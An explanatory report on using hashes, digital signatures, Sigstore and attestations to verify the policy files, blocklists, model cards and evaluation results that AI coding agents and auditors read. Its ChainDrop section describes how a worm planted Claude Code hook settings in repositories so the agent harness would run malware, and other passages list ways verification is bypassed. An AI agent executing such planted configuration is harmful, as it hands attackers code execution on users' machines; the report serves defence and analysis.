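# Cryptographic verification of the safety files that AI agents read at runtime

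## What agents read while they work, and whom they trust for it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, running commands, opening web pages, editing files and reading the results. Some of the files it reads matter for safety because they state what the agent may do, which websites it must avoid, or how a model performed in a test. Cryptographic verification uses mathematics to check who signed such a file and whether anyone has changed it since, so the reader relies less on trusting the company that delivered it.

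Software distributors built most of the methods before AI agents existed, to protect programs on the way to users' machines. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that openly available machine learning models now face the same risks, such as an attacker replacing a model with malware. They explored signing models with Sigstore, a system from open-source software. The same tools apply to simpler files, including safety artifacts. In this report, a safety artifact is any file that an agent or an auditor consults about what an agent may do or how safe a system is.

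### Four kinds of safety artifact

A policy file sets the rules for an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads such rules from settings files. An example in Anthropic's documentation lets the agent run a project's tests but forbids it to download with `curl` or read a folder of secrets. A company can also set rules for all its staff. An administrator types them into a web console, Anthropic's servers store them, and each copy of Claude Code fetches them at startup and every hour while it runs.

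A blocklist names the things an agent must refuse, such as web domains or software packages. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, the administrator's guide to its coding agent Codex, shows a blocklist within a larger policy file that lists both denied and allowed domains. OpenAI's network policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

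A model card describes what a model can do and where it falls short. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, notes that the scores on a card often come from the model's author.

An evaluation result records one score and what it measures. On Hugging Face, it is a few lines of text in the model's folder that give the benchmark, the task and the score. The entry can also include a date, a link to the source and a token that Hugging Face describes as "Cryptographic proof of auditable evaluation", but none of these is required. According to EvalEval, a project that collects evaluation results, anyone can propose a score for any model, and the model's author can reject the proposal or hide the result on the model's own page. The author, who has the most at stake in the score, therefore has a good deal of control over where readers see it.

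The program that runs the agent needs the policy file and the blocklist before the agent acts. Model cards are mostly for people who are choosing or inspecting a model, though an agent that picks a model for part of its task may read one too. A card or a score is useful only if outsiders can see it, while a policy may have to stay inside the company. For example, OpenAI's sample policy names the customer's trusted code repositories and internal build systems, and Anthropic delivers an organisation's settings only to sessions that use that organisation's credentials. Publishing a blocklist lets outsiders inspect it, but also lets attackers see which addresses it has missed. Any method that requires publishing a file will therefore suit some of these artifacts much better than others.

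### Publisher, provider, harness, agent, auditor

The publisher writes an artifact and signs it, if it is signed at all. The provider is the company that serves the file or runs the model. The harness is an ordinary program around the language model that gives it tasks, runs the commands it outputs and returns the results. An auditor is an outsider who checks, perhaps months later, which rules applied and whether the published claims are true.

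For Claude Code's central settings, the customer's administrator is the publisher, Anthropic is the provider and Claude Code is the harness. One company often fills several of these roles. A provider that issues a card for its own model is also the publisher, so no independent party vouches for the file.

Verification depends more on the harness than on the model. A language model receives text, and it cannot tell from that text who wrote a paragraph attributed to the security team. The harness can run a calculation on the raw file before any of it reaches the model, and it can block forbidden commands. But the provider usually supplies the harness too, so a customer who distrusts the provider's server may be relying on the provider's program to check it. The user is another weak point. Anthropic calls its server-delivered settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because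 users can bypass them without administrator rights on devices that the organisation does not manage.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually printed as 64 characters, whether the file holds one word or a ten-gigabyte video. *SHA-256 Hashing Explained*, an online tutorial, shows that the hash of `hello` begins with 2cf24dba. Adding one byte, an exclamation mark, produces a hash that begins with ce06092f and does not resemble the first. A reader who already knows the right hash can therefore detect a change of one letter in a blocklist of any length.

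A reader who checks only a file's hash learns nothing about its author. WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, a proposal for web browsers, points out that a file with the expected content passes a hash check regardless of who made it or which server sent it.

Digital signatures fill that gap. Each signer has a pair of mathematically related large numbers, called keys, and keeps the private key secret while sharing the public key freely. Signing software combines the private key with the file (in practice, with the file's hash) to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact file. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists three protections: authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation, which means that the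 signer cannot credibly deny the signature later. The entry excludes confidentiality; signing a policy file does not hide its contents.

A public key is only a number, but a certificate can show whose it is. NIST defines a certificate as a digital document, signed by a certificate authority, that binds an identifier to a public key. The reader checks the authority's signature with the authority's own public key, which typically came with the operating system or the browser. The checking has to stop at a key or component that the reader accepts without further proof, which security engineers call the root of trust.

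### What a secure connection already protects

Agents commonly fetch files over HTTPS, the same kind of secure connection that people use for banking. The server shows a certificate for its domain name, and the agent and server encrypt everything they send each other. This prevents anyone on the network between them from reading the policy file in transit or altering it unnoticed.

W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, states that secure connections "authenticate only the server, not the content", and that an attacker or administrator with access to the server can change the content at will. For web pages that load scripts from other companies' servers, the draft proposes that the page's author include the script's expected hash in the page, so that the browser refuses to run a script that doesn't match. This works because the hash and the script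 come from different places. If one provider serves both a blocklist and its hash, whoever controls the server can replace both and the check will still pass.

Even a hash from an independent place shows only that the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded it. Nesbitt (2026) makes this point in *Signing is for the bad days*, in reply to developers who ask what a signature could add when they already have a secure connection and a stored hash. The hash cannot show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes", which matters when something goes wrong, such as when somebody breaks into a build server or swaps a file on a mirror.

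The connection also doesn't protect a file after it is saved to disk, and both coding agents keep copies there. Codex stores the policy it has fetched as a signed cache entry and fetches a new one if the entry has expired or become corrupted. In Claude Code, a policy can specify which proxy to route traffic through and which certificate authorities to accept, so a doctored copy could redirect the request meant to replace it. Claude Code therefore doesn't apply those cached values until the server has confirmed the policy for the session. These precautions protect the local copy, but they don't give the customer grounds for believing that the server sent the right policy in the first place.

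### Version 42 of a blocklist

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, and before each task the harness fetches the provider's policy file and version 42 of the provider's blocklist of malicious domains. Even if the connection is secure and both files arrive, several things may still be wrong.

- Someone with access to the server has altered a few bytes of the blocklist, and one domain no longer matches.
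- The policy file names the provider as its author, but somebody else wrote it.
- The server has sent version 41. The provider did sign it, last month, and it lacks the newest entries.
- This agent has received a version 42 of its own, while other customers and the auditor see the ordinary one.
- The company asks for the card of the model it is using and gets the card of a different model.
- A file is intact, current and correctly signed, and a claim in it is false, such as a test score that nobody obtained.
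- The harness never runs the check, or runs it, gets a failure and carries on.

A signature from a key the reader has good reason to trust deals with the first two but does little for the others. Version 41 still has a valid signature, and a publisher can sign a false score as easily as a true one. The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse authorship with truth. EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark* offers a "verified" mark for results submitted through an account in the organisation's group on Hugging Face. The mark identifies who submitted the number, based on the platform's account system, but it is not evidence that anyone reran the test.

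An agent can end up with stale files or missing checks without any attack. If Claude Code cannot fetch its settings from Anthropic's server when it starts, by default it uses the settings it saved last time. On a machine that has never fetched any, it runs without the server's settings, though rules installed on the device still apply. An administrator can instead make it fail closed, refusing to start until it has a fresh copy. Developers then cannot work whenever the server is unreachable, which is presumably why the stricter behaviour is optional for most customers.

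### Why attackers want these files: ChainDrop

The policy that an organisation delivers to Claude Code may include hooks, which are shell commands that run on each developer's machine at set moments, such as after every file edit. In an interactive session, Claude Code shows the user such settings and asks for approval before applying them. It cannot ask during an unattended run, so it applies the settings for that run without approval, and anyone who can write to the policy file can therefore run code on the machine.

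The ChainDrop worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to the next, exploited the same feature in August 2026. It spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) traces it to the compromised maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads in the previous month. ChainDrop collected passwords and access tokens from each infected machine, then used the stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's other packages. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages.

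Microsoft reports that the worm could also spread by using stolen GitHub credentials to add configuration files for Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code to the victim's code repositories. The entries in these files were set to run the malware when a Claude Code session began or a folder was opened in Visual Studio Code. According to Elastic Security Labs, a developer could be infected just by opening the repository. In the copy analyzed by Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, only the Visual Studio Code entry led to working malware, so there is stronger evidence that the worm was meant to run through Claude Code than that it did harm that way.

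The ChainDrop worm planted commands for the harness, not text meant to influence the model. Pillar Security, a security vendor, distinguishes attacks on the model, on its written instructions and on the harness, and classes ChainDrop as an attack on the harness. The worm also wrote to project files in repositories, which are separate from the policies that Anthropic or OpenAI serve to organisations. Anthropic lists four settings files that Claude Code reads in addition to anything an organisation delivers from the console, so there are other files to protect even when the central policy is well guarded.

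The attack exploited the assumption that a settings file in the expected folder reflects what the project's owners want. A secure connection didn't help, since the planted file was already in the repository and GitHub would deliver it intact to anyone who asked. Human review offered little protection because, as Unit 42 remarks, few developers would think to audit such files.

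## Whether the file has changed: hash commitments

A project that kept a hash of each of its settings files could detect if a worm such as ChainDrop rewrote one. The hash must be made before the attack and stored where the attacker cannot change it. Cryptographers call a hash stored or published in advance a commitment, because it ties its maker to one exact file.

A hash check establishes integrity, which means only that the bytes a reader holds now are the bytes that somebody hashed earlier. The publisher computes the hash h = H(x) of a file x. Later, the reader receives a file y and computes H(y). If H(y) = h, the reader concludes that y = x.

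Possible files outnumber possible hashes, so some files must share a hash. A matching hash is therefore good evidence that a file is unchanged only as long as nobody can find two files that share one. An outsider who wants to replace somebody else's blocklist has to match an existing hash, which takes about 2^256 guesses for SHA-256. A dishonest publisher has an easier job because it can vary both a strict policy to show and a lax one to use until their hashes match. That takes about 2^128 guesses, which is still far out of reach. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* that practical attacks had produced matching pairs only for a version of SHA-256 cut down to 31 of its 64 steps, a record they set out to improve.

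In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a proposal for recording what agents do, Brömme (2026) limits what a matching hash shows to existence and integrity, meaning that the file existed in this form by the time of the commitment and has not changed since. A match does not show who wrote the file, whether they had the authority to, whether its contents are true, or whether it is current.

The program must also use the same copy that it checked. APT, Debian's package installer, had a flaw that broke this rule. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, an attacker on the network path could replace a package after APT had verified it, and so run code with full control of the machine. The flaw was not in the hash function. A harness that hashes a policy file and then reads it from disk again also assumes that the file has not changed in between.

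### Pinning one file or many

Software developers already use hash commitments to control which outside packages go into their programs. A package manager, the tool that downloads those packages, usually keeps a lockfile, which *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) describes as a record of the exact versions it chose. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) distinguishes pinning a version from pinning a hash. A pinned version can still refer to different files later, because PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, lets maintainers add files to a release for up to 14 days, and GitHub lets a project move a version tag to different code. With a pinned hash, the installer checks the downloaded file's hash against the one in the lockfile before it runs anything, so it can detect a changed file even if somebody has broken into PyPI or GitHub.

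A blocklist's version number is also a label, and a server can attach "version 42" to any file. Pinning the hash of version 42 lets the customer reject a substituted file, but it also rejects version 43 and the new entries it was published to add. Pinning therefore works much better for files that rarely change, such as a policy the customer has already reviewed, than for a blocklist that changes every day.

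One hash can cover a whole folder. The publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes and then hashes the list. Changing any file changes its entry in the list, and therefore the list's hash. *A Look In the Mirror*, a study of ten package managers, describes the same idea for package records, where a signature on one root file protects every record whose hash the file contains. Tournoij (2026) explains in *Dependencies should be fetched directly from VCS* that the Go programming language checks a hash of all the files in a package. The OpenSSF's Model Signing project does something similar for the files of a large model.

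The reader has to check that every listed file is present and matches its hash, and also that every file present is on the list. An unlisted file has no hash to compare against, and ChainDrop spread partly by adding configuration files to repositories.

### When the same policy has two hashes

Many safety artifacts are in JSON, a text format for names and values in which the same content can be written in many ways. Two programs may list the allowed and denied domains in different orders, or write the same number as 4.5 and 4.50. An agent would normally behave the same way with either file, but the files' hashes differ. Brömme warns of this problem in records of agent activity, where two systems may hash different bytes while their operators believe they have hashed the same event.

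In *RFC 8785*, Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define one fixed form for programs to produce before hashing. The program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names alphabetically at every level, writes numbers and text the way JavaScript does, and encodes the result in UTF-8. In their example, 1E30 becomes 1e+30, and 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. The second number loses a digit because the scheme holds numbers at standard 64-bit precision, so numbers that need more precision must be written as text. The scheme also forbids an object from using the same name twice, which is useful in a policy because programs can disagree about which of two conflicting entries counts.

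An auditor who finds a mismatch can't assume that anyone changed the rules, because files with the same rules can still have different hashes. The scheme keeps list items in their original order, so two blocklists with the same domains in a different order don't match. It also leaves accented letters unchanged, although Unicode, the standard character set, can represent some of them in more than one way.

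*RFC 8785* is an informational document, not an internet standard, but developers use it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes software that converts agent cards, the documents with which AI agents introduce themselves to one another, to RFC 8785's canonical form before checking their hashes. A publisher can avoid this conversion by committing to the exact bytes it serves, but then any program that reformats the file in transit will cause a false alarm.

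### Committing to a document nobody has seen

An author can publish the hash of a private document now and the text later, and readers can then check that the two match. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues did this in April 2026, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, for security flaws that an Anthropic model had found in other organisations' software. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without details outsiders would have struggled to verify many of the claims. The researchers published SHA-3 hashes of the undisclosed findings and promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

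Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger of such hashes, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. Each is the hash of a JSON document with sorted names and no spaces. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the document's fields, which include the affected project, a technical description, the severity ratings and the hash of a second file that demonstrates the flaw. Once the disclosure period ends, anyone can download the document and recompute its hash. If the outside security firm has revised its severity rating, the page shows the new rating beside the original, so it would be hard to present the revision as the first assessment. The same method could work for a policy that must stay confidential while it is in force.

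If a committed text is short, someone may be able to guess it from its hash. Suppose a provider commits to a test score between 0.0 and 100.0, with one decimal place. There are only 1,001 possible scores, and a laptop can hash them all in well under a second and find the match. The standard remedy is to add a long random value to the text before hashing and keep it secret until the reveal, so that a guesser needs that value too. Anthropic lists no random value among its fields, but it probably doesn't need one, since anyone is unlikely to guess a technical description word for word.

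A commitment does not oblige its author to reveal anything. Someone could commit to ten contradictory forecasts and later open only the one that came true. Anthropic's rule that hashes never leave the ledger gives some protection, because readers can count the entries that stay closed. But if the company withdraws an entry before the reveal, or marks it as a duplicate, outsiders see only a hash, a date and that label, and cannot check the reason. Such changes affect the published totals, three of which fell in the November update, mainly because Anthropic had found that many reported flaws duplicated others in its own records. The deadline that Carlini and colleagues set also starts only when someone reports the flaw, so an unreported finding has no deadline.

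The "date committed" is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic takes it from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed. An outsider can be sure only that the hash existed by the date someone other than Anthropic saw it, for instance in a saved copy of the page. As Brömme points out, readers of a log that an organisation runs for itself still have to trust that organisation.

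### Twenty-five package managers and a malicious repository

All of this assumes that the program compares the hashes. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested that assumption for the security company Trail of Bits on 25 of the most popular package managers. Ryan installed each one in an isolated Ubuntu system and routed its traffic through a program that took the place of the package repository and added malicious code to the packages. The test systems accepted this program's certificate, so the secure connection gave no warning, just as it would give none if an attacker had broken into the real server. Ryan tried each package manager with and without a lockfile, and counted an attack as successful if the sample project ran the malicious code.

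| Check | Result | Package managers |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Verifies every package (2) | Go, vcpkg |
| Hashes | Verifies if there is a lockfile (9) | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
| Hashes | Needs a lockfile and extra steps (5) | Conda, Gradle, Pip, NuGet, Pub |
| Hashes | Does not verify with a lockfile, or not applicable (9) | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |
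| Signatures | Verifies by default (1) | Go |
| Signatures | Verifies if configured (6) | Bundler, Gem, Gradle, Maven, npm, NuGet |
| Signatures | Checking code missing or incomplete (9) | Bun, cpanminus, Pip, pnpm, Poetry, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, uv, Yarn |
| Signatures | No signatures to check (9) | Cargo, CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, Conda, Pub, R, SwiftPM, vcpkg |

Only Go and vcpkg, a package manager for C and C++, detected the attack without a lockfile. Pip, the standard installer for Python, needed extra steps to detect it even with one. Some tools stored hashes but used them in ways that gave no protection against tampering. Ryan attributes the gaps to deliberate design choices, competing priorities and the difficulty of making such checks convenient for developers. Lockfiles are also used for other purposes, such as speeding up builds, so a project can have one for years without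 anyone relying on it for security.

The signature results are worse. Nine package managers have signatures, but the code to check them is missing or incomplete. Customers therefore learn very little from a provider's claim that its policy files are signed unless they also know what the harness does with the signatures.

Ryan tested the latest versions with default flags, on projects set up from quickstart guides, so the results describe what a developer gets without extra effort, not how carefully run companies configure their tools. The simulated attacker controlled the web servers but had no private signing keys. The test did not cover a compromised maintainer, which is how ChainDrop got into npm.

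The "does not verify" group also includes tools to which the lockfile test did not apply. Neffenger (2025), in *Unpacking lockfiles in different package managers*, had already objected when an earlier comparison faulted Gradle, a build tool for Java, for leaving checksums out of its lockfile. Gradle verifies checksums through a separate feature. Maven, another Java tool, is in the "does not verify" group, but its users can check hashes with an optional feature called Trusted Checksums.

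### Where the first hash comes from

The first time a package manager installs a package, its lockfile has no entry to check the file against, so many registries publish a hash beside each file. PyPI, for example, puts it in the download link, according to *content addressing in package managers* (2026). A hash served beside its file will detect a damaged download, but not tampering by an attacker who controls the server. The package manager may then write the hash of a malicious file into a new lockfile, and every later check will pass. Schütze says the advice on pinning is for developers who have already vetted, or decided to trust, the versions they use.

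Codecov is a company that measures how much of a program its tests cover. Nesbitt recounts that after Codecov's build system produced the script that customers run, somebody altered it in storage. A hash recorded before the change would have exposed the alteration, but a customer who first downloaded and pinned the script afterwards would have pinned the altered version.

Go avoids the problem by checking each download against a separate public database of known hashes, which a developer can use even when installing a package for the first time. The developer then relies on that database, but an attacker has to compromise both the database and the server that holds the code.

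When a provider supplies both a policy and its hash, the customer has to take the first version on trust but can save the hash. The provider then cannot change the text and present it as the original. That may be enough for an auditor who asks in March which policy the provider served in January. The saved hash doesn't help an agent reading the policy on its first day, and the same problem returns with every update, when someone has to decide whether to accept a new hash. Ryan proposes, according to the summary in Nesbitt's October 17 issue, that lockfiles record the signer's identity, which can stay the same across versions.

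## Who signed the file: identity-based signing and Sigstore

A customer who wants to recognise each new version of a blocklist by its signer needs authenticity, which means that the file comes from the signer it names. But a signature mathematically ties the file only to a key, and linking that key to an identity has long been the hard part. PyPI's *attestation internals* describes the goal as being able to say "Alice signed for foo" instead of "Key 0x1234... signed for foo".

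### Keys that last for years

Traditionally, Alice makes one key pair, guards the private key for years and publishes the public key. Readers need the public key to check her signatures, and if they fetch it from her website, an attacker who controls the website can give them a different one. If she loses the private key, she has to persuade everyone to accept a replacement. Sigstore's *Overview* lists this as a weakness of traditional signing, because an attacker would also ask people to accept a new key. A thief who steals the private key can sign anything in her name, and Red Hat points out that every file the key ever signed then becomes suspect. An ordinary signature has no trustworthy date that would help readers tell Alice's files from the thief's.

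The tools were also hard to use. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, cite a study by Whitten and Tygar, who found the encryption and signing program PGP 5.0 too complex for non-experts. Later researchers found similar problems in PGP 9. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023. Red Hat claims, without giving figures, that most teams don't sign at all if they have to look after keys.

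### How Sigstore signs a file

Sigstore is a free public service, backed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), that lets a signer use a private key once and throw it away. The signer proves who they are by logging in to an existing account. A provider would use Sigstore to sign version 43 of its blocklist as follows.

1. The signing program, commonly one called Cosign, sends the signer to log in with an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The identity provider returns a token, a short signed message that states the account's email address. An automated build has nobody to log in, so the platform that runs it issues a token naming the workflow, which is the script that did the work.
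2. Cosign creates a new key pair in memory and never writes the private key to disk.
3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the account name with the new private key, to show that it holds that key. According to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, Fulcio fetches the identity provider's own public keys, checks the token against them, checks the signed account name, and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the account. It also enters the certificate in a public log. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes.
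4. Cosign signs the blocklist and discards the private key.
5. Cosign sends the blocklist's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. A transparency log is a public record built so that readers can detect an altered or missing entry.

When a customer's harness reads the blocklist a week later, the certificate has expired, so the harness must verify that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. If Fulcio issued the certificate at 14:00 and a trusted clock recorded the signature at 14:01, the signature remains acceptable next week or next year. If the clock recorded it at 14:11, the check fails because the certificate had already expired.

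The signer must not control that clock. Sigstore first relied on Rekor's clock, but Sigstore acknowledges in *Timestamps* that outsiders cannot verify it and that Rekor could change a recorded time without detection, because the log's structure does not protect the time. Rekor v2, whose first public log dates from October 2025, uses a separate timestamp authority instead. The authority signs the time together with the signature, so the timestamp is evidence that the signature, and not just the file, existed by then. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the old log continues to run alongside the new one during the transition.

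Anyone can run a timestamp authority, and users can choose one independent of Sigstore. But Cosign uses Sigstore's own by default, so a user who changes nothing gets the certificate, the log entry and the timestamp from the same organisation.

The customer no longer depends on the publisher to protect a key for years, but now depends on Fulcio, the identity provider and the security of the signer's account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes what an attacker could do after taking over each component. Somebody who controlled Fulcio could issue certificates in any name and sign any software with them. The certificates would appear in the public log, but the real owner of the name could find them only if somebody was monitoring it. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions manage the root of trust that secures the keys of all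 these services.

### A valid signature from a stranger

To verify version 43, the harness recomputes the file's hash and checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It then checks that Fulcio signed the certificate, that the recorded time falls within the 10 minutes, and that Rekor has the entry. A stranger's blocklist can pass all of these checks, because anyone can open a Google or GitHub account and use it to sign a file through Sigstore, which produces a valid signature by that person.

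The harness must also compare the name in the certificate with a name it already had. Sigstore advises users to decide which Sigstore installation, identity provider and identity they expect before they verify anything. The installation matters because anyone can set one up, and its operator may not check tokens carefully. The keys for checking it must come from somewhere other than Fulcio, which could supply false keys if it were compromised. Identity providers also differ in how well they verify their users' identities and how they handle stolen accounts.

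Sigstore's worked example is a Java library called ristretto. The user tells Cosign to expect GitHub's build service as the identity provider and to accept any workflow in ristretto's repository. A looser pattern that specified only GitHub would accept a file signed by any GitHub user. A pattern limited to a single workflow on a single branch would be stricter, but it would reject a legitimate release if the project renamed the workflow.

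Like the first hash, the expected name has to come from a trusted source. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* recommends that projects publish the name where only trusted people can change it. The Python Software Foundation, for instance, keeps a table of signed Python releases with each release manager's email address and identity provider. A project has to update such a table only when its staff or build system changes.

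Even when a signature has the right name, Sigstore guarantees only that it was made by somebody who logged in to that account at that time. A thief with the account's password can also produce a valid signature. The signature doesn't show that the owner should have signed the file or that the file is any good.

Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 organisations about how identity-based signing works in practice. They found that it eases the old problems with keys, but integration difficulties, privacy concerns and organisational factors still hold back adoption. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, because the first invitations went to steering committee members of in-toto, a related project, and 13 of the 17 worked at organisations that use Sigstore.

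The privacy concern would apply to some safety artifacts, because the public log shows the signer's identity, though not the file itself. A company that signed a confidential policy this way would reveal which account or workflow signs its policies and roughly how often they change. It could run a private Sigstore installation instead, but then outsiders could not audit the log.

### What the signer is claiming

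A plain signature on a blocklist doesn't record what the signer meant by it. They may have written the list, built it from other data, reviewed it, or simply passed it on. Software developers handle this with signed statements, in which the signer makes an explicit claim about a file. (The software field calls them attestations.)

The usual format is the in-toto statement. It contains a subject, which lists the name and hash of each file concerned, a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim, and a predicate, which holds the claim itself. The signature covers the whole statement, so any edit to the claim breaks the signature. The claim also can't be attached to a different file, because that file's hash would not match the one in the subject.

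SLSA, a framework for securing how software gets built, defines one such claim, called build provenance. It names the source repository, the commit (the exact saved state of the code) and the workflow that produced the file (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). An auditor could use it to trace a new domain in version 43 of a blocklist back to the change that added it, but not to determine whether the domain belonged on the list.

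A publish statement covers only who uploaded the file. An npm package with provenance has both a build provenance statement, signed under a Sigstore certificate, and a publish statement, signed with the registry's own key. PyPI uses its own publish statement in place of SLSA provenance, and Nesbitt found just one statement of this kind on the main file of pip 26.2.2, Python's package installer. Both registries can have signed statements for a package, but those statements cover different things.

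It also matters whether the author or the distributor signs. Debian builds packages on its own machines from source code that vetted members upload, so its signature is good evidence of where a package came from. A language registry that signs whatever it receives can show only that the bytes match what somebody uploaded. As Nesbitt points out, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a legitimate one. A provider that automatically signed every file leaving its policy server would give customers the weaker assurance.

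A missing statement can also be useful evidence. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. Their first malicious releases came out of the project's own workflow with valid statements, but a later batch, uploaded with a leaked token, had none, so investigators could tell the two apart. A missing statement is most useful as evidence where projects routinely publish them, but statements are still a nuisance to produce. In a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, cited by Nesbitt, the main obstacles to adoption were complex implementation and unclear communication.

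### From software packages to models

Model developers began to use the same methods in 2025. On April 4, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of OpenSSF's model-signing software. A specification of the file format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed in June.

The OMS software applies the method for hashing a folder to a model, whose files can be tens of gigabytes, and signs the resulting list of hashes, called a manifest, once. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that signing each file separately would let somebody combine properly signed files that were never meant to work together. Because each file still has its own hash, a computer can hash files in parallel, and a user can check only the files they need. Red Hat demonstrated the check on a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model.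 It signed the folder, deleted the configuration file, ran the verification again and got an error.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys as alternatives to Sigstore identities. A customer told that a model has an OMS signature therefore still has to find out which kind it is and how to recognise the signer.

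The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, set out a wider plan in *Signing ML Artifacts* (September 2025). It describes three kinds of claim that a named party might sign: that a model has a certain hash, that it came from a certain process and inputs, or that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. Readers first decide whether they trust the party, then check the signature, and trust that party less in future if a claim turns out to be false. This is a sensible way to hold publishers to account, but it works only if somebody finds out that a claim was false.

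Signing protects customers from a malicious distributor who alters a model only if they verify the signature and check that it comes from a signer they have good reason to expect. Even then, the distributor can give them an old version that the producer signed. CoSAI therefore overstates the benefit when it describes the risk of a distributor altering a model as "completely eliminated".

### Who signs models and skills

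NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, shortly before version 1.0 came out. It signs with its own certificate, not a Sigstore identity. Under the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download that certificate from NGC, so the first check relies on the same service that supplies the model. Keeping the certificate gives more protection in later checks, much as saving a hash does. The page also shows a "Signed" badge on Meta's Llama 3.1. Since users verify the catalogue's models with NVIDIA's certificate, the badge means that NVIDIA published this copy, not that Meta signed it.

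IBM began signing its models with Granite 4.0, a family of open models released in October 2025, and signs every version it posts on Hugging Face. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports IBM's claim that these were the world's first models to be certified under the ISO 42001 standard and cryptographically signed. The claim can be right only if it means the first models to be both certified and signed, because NVIDIA had already been signing models for months. As Sigstore recommends, the command in IBM's *Signature verification* specifies an IBM email address as the expected signer and IBM's own login service as the identity provider. IBM still labels the feature experimental.

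Google tried a different arrangement with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Authors do no extra work, which removes the main reason for not signing. But the signature covers the model only from upload onward. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could change a model between the end of training and its publication.

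NVIDIA has also started signing agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent to use a particular tool. An agent reads these files while it works, so they are more like a policy file than model weights are. NVIDIA scans the folder for risky content, completes a "skill card" describing the skill's owner, limits and dependencies, and then signs everything together. The signature proves that the released skill is the one NVIDIA signed, but NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* warns that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe".

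By default, the check should fail if anyone has added a file to the folder, which would catch the kind of planted file that ChainDrop used. NVIDIA recommends this strict setting for production in its documentation, but the sample commands in its announcement of the skills include the option that ignores unsigned files. A developer who copies those commands gets a success message even if the folder contains extra files. The announcement describes the signing as a public experiment.

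### Agent cards and missing signatures

Red Hat combines most of these pieces to verify agent cards. A GitHub workflow signs each card through Sigstore and includes SLSA provenance. Before other agents see the card, Rossoctl, a program that manages agents on a company's servers, checks the signature, compares the signer with the expected repository and workflow, and looks for the entry in Rekor. A separate system checks that the card belongs to the agent presenting it. Red Hat acknowledges that neither check shows that the agent has the skills its card lists.

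Administrators can start in audit mode, in which Rossoctl records failures but blocks nothing, to see which teams' cards would fail. Once they switch to enforcement, a card with a bad signature never becomes active.

Red Hat's system still accepts a card with no signature, even under enforcement. It treats a missing signature as a sign that the team hasn't adopted signing yet, which is reasonable during a migration. But this assumes that nobody has removed the signature, and an attacker who can replace the card could presumably remove its signature too. An organisation can close this gap only by requiring signatures on all its cards. Red Hat published the work in August 2026 as an open-source project, not as a supported product.

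### Cards, datasets and policies

Much of this is about models, and the position for safety artifacts is patchier.

| File | What developers can sign now | What they plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or evaluation result | The file itself, if it is in the signed model folder | Separate fields inside the signed statement |
| Dataset | Files that travel with a model | Signatures for datasets in their own right |
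| Skill card | The file itself, in NVIDIA's signed skills | Standardised test results for skills |
| Agent card | The whole card, in Red Hat's project | Checks on the skills an agent claims |
| Policy file or blocklist | Any file, with Sigstore's general tools | Not among the next steps that OpenSSF and CoSAI name |

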